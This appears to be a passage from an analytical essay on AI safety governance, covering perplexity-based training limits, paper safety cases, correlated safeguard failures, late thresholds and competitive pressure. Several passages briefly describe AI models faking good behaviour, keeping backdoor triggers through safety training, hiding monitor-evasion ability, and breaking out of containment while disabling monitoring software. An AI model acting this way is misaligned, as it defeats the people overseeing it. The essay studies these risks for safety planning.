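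Perplexity also covers only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and leaves out the later training that teaches it to solve problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, though the later model was far more capable. He still considers perplexity useful, and its rapid improvement since then is a reason to watch it. He also quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. A company could stop training exactly at an agreed perplexity and still not know beforehand what a model at that level could do.

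Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but gave three reasons why loss alone is a poor basis for a limit.

The most important problem is that a limit based on loss overlooks reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and OpenAI's later model o3 had roughly the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that they scored 127 and 149 on a general scale of capability. The limit would even have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, says that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137.

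Kaplan also objects that companies could easily get around a limit by changing their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. A badly designed limit might also push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning exercises, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

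Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough estimate of how much a limit could slow progress. Ivanov found that, among models with public weights, capability at a given perplexity still rose about 52% as fast as it did among the best open models overall. If this also applied to the leading companies, a year's progress would take about 23 months under a limit, or between 16 and 34 months given the statistical uncertainty. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to them, especially if a limit left later training as the only way to improve.

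Pachocki had suggested using perplexity alongside other measurements, so the two companies' positions are closer than the exchange might imply. Kaplan would add a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Those measures relate more directly to the danger than perplexity does, but evasion is hard to measure because a model that is good at it may also conceal that ability. Kaplan suggests combining the measures with a waiting period after a company finishes training a new model. By the logic of option value, a wait like the 14 days Anthropic has promised is useful only if staff run tests that could change their minds.

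### Arguing towards a fixed conclusion

All these rules depend on somebody being willing to stop. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for thirty years. They treated the safety case as paperwork and left about 40% of the hazards they had listed unresolved.

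Safety engineers call this "paper safety". An AI company has stronger reasons to produce it, because by the time anyone writes the case, the company may have spent heavily on the model and announced a release date. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has objected that developers would do better to collect evidence than to argue for a conclusion. Feakins and colleagues answer that in a proper safety case, the evidence is collected throughout development. That helps if the evidence can still change the design, but not if the people collecting it already know which conclusion they are expected to support.

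Some AI researchers propose that reviewers read an opposing "risk case" alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues point out that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. OpenAI's dissent report is a similar idea and seems worth trying, since even a weak critic can notice a missing hazard. Its effect will depend on whether critics can raise valid objections without risking a promotion. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, shows that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all sent their hardest decisions to internal bodies. Kent's advice about colliders would help here. Before training a model, a company could publish how much risk it will accept and which test results would make it cancel.

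### Safeguards that fail together

Companies that admit no single safeguard is reliable usually add more. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) shows that the common-cause problem from reactor safety also applies to these safeguards. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together once in ten billion times if they are independent, but 10% of the time if they fail in the same circumstances.

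Dung and Mai compared seven alignment methods and seven conditions under which such methods might fail, and tentatively concluded that the methods share many of these failure conditions. For example, several methods could fail at once if a model's abilities jumped suddenly, or if it had learned early in training to fake good behaviour. Some experimental evidence supports this worry. Researchers gave a model a hidden habit of misbehaving whenever it saw a certain trigger, and the habit survived three standard kinds of safety training.

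A less reliable safeguard can be the better one to add if it fails independently of the existing one. Suppose an existing monitor fails 10% of the time. Adding a second monitor that fails 5% of the time, but always in cases where the first also fails, leaves a 5% chance that both fail. Adding one that fails 20% of the time, independently of the first, leaves a 2% chance.

OpenAI's three layers are alignment training, containment and monitoring, which differ from one another more than three kinds of alignment training would. But a model that is very good at hacking might defeat both containment and monitoring, by breaking out of its environment and disabling the software that monitors it. A safety case should identify what would defeat each layer, and whether any one thing would defeat them all.

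### Thresholds that come too late

Testers can show that a model has an ability, but they may miss others. Mowshowitz argued in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that no team of testers, however skilled, will find everything that internet users collectively will eventually find, so companies need to set their thresholds below the point of real danger.

Companies also need time to build the safeguards. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80 on some test, scores rise by 5 points a month, and the safeguards take six months to build. Work has to start at a score of 50. If users can get 10 points more out of a model than testers can, it has to start at 40. If progress then doubles in speed, the starting point drops to 10. A threshold that was cautious when the company wrote it can therefore become reckless if progress speeds up.

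Something like this happened with Astra. When OpenAI reported in August that the model might meet its "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, the level at which its own policy requires safeguards during development, the company was still strengthening its monitoring and containment. The threshold did contribute to the pause in work on Astra, but only after the model had arrived, and it was meant to ensure that the protections were ready before then.

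The EU code's requirement to forecast when a model will reach the next tier should help with this, and forecasts over a few months have been more accurate than longer-range ones. Since most forecasters have underestimated AI progress, a company would be wise to plan for an earlier date than its median forecast.

### Competitors who do not stop

If a company pauses, its rivals may carry on. Dung and Mai call the cost of making a system safe a "safety tax", and the higher it is, the fewer companies will accept it. Limiting AI to its 2010 capabilities would prevent catastrophe, but nobody would agree to it. According to Constantin, OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and gives this as a reason for shared rules.

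The pilot example shows what a rival does to the calculation. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a competitor will release the same technology without any pilot, whatever the first developer does. For society, running the pilot is now worth about

0.5 × 29 + 0.5 × (−110) ≈ −41,

compared with −110 if the first developer also skips it. The competitor has destroyed much of the benefit of caution, but caution is still better than joining in. If the competitor is certain to release, the pilot makes no difference to the result. The calculation is a reason to seek an agreement, and a poor excuse for abandoning safeguards while rivals might still be persuaded.

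Companies sometimes reply that a careful developer should stay ahead so that it can build defences and influence the rules. This could be right if the developer is more careful than its rivals and uses its lead for safety. But every company can make this argument about itself, and if they all act on it, none of them will slow down.

The biologists who paused in 1974 could largely trust one another, because they shared funders and journals and would soon have heard about anyone who cheated. AI companies work in secret and compete for enormous sums. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026, calls for common measurements and incident reports, coordinated between countries. Inspectors could check a perplexity limit by testing each company's models on the same unpublished text, though they would also need to examine the training to catch a company that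 had deliberately worsened its score. Altman and Brockman have not said who would check, or what would happen to a company that went over the limit.
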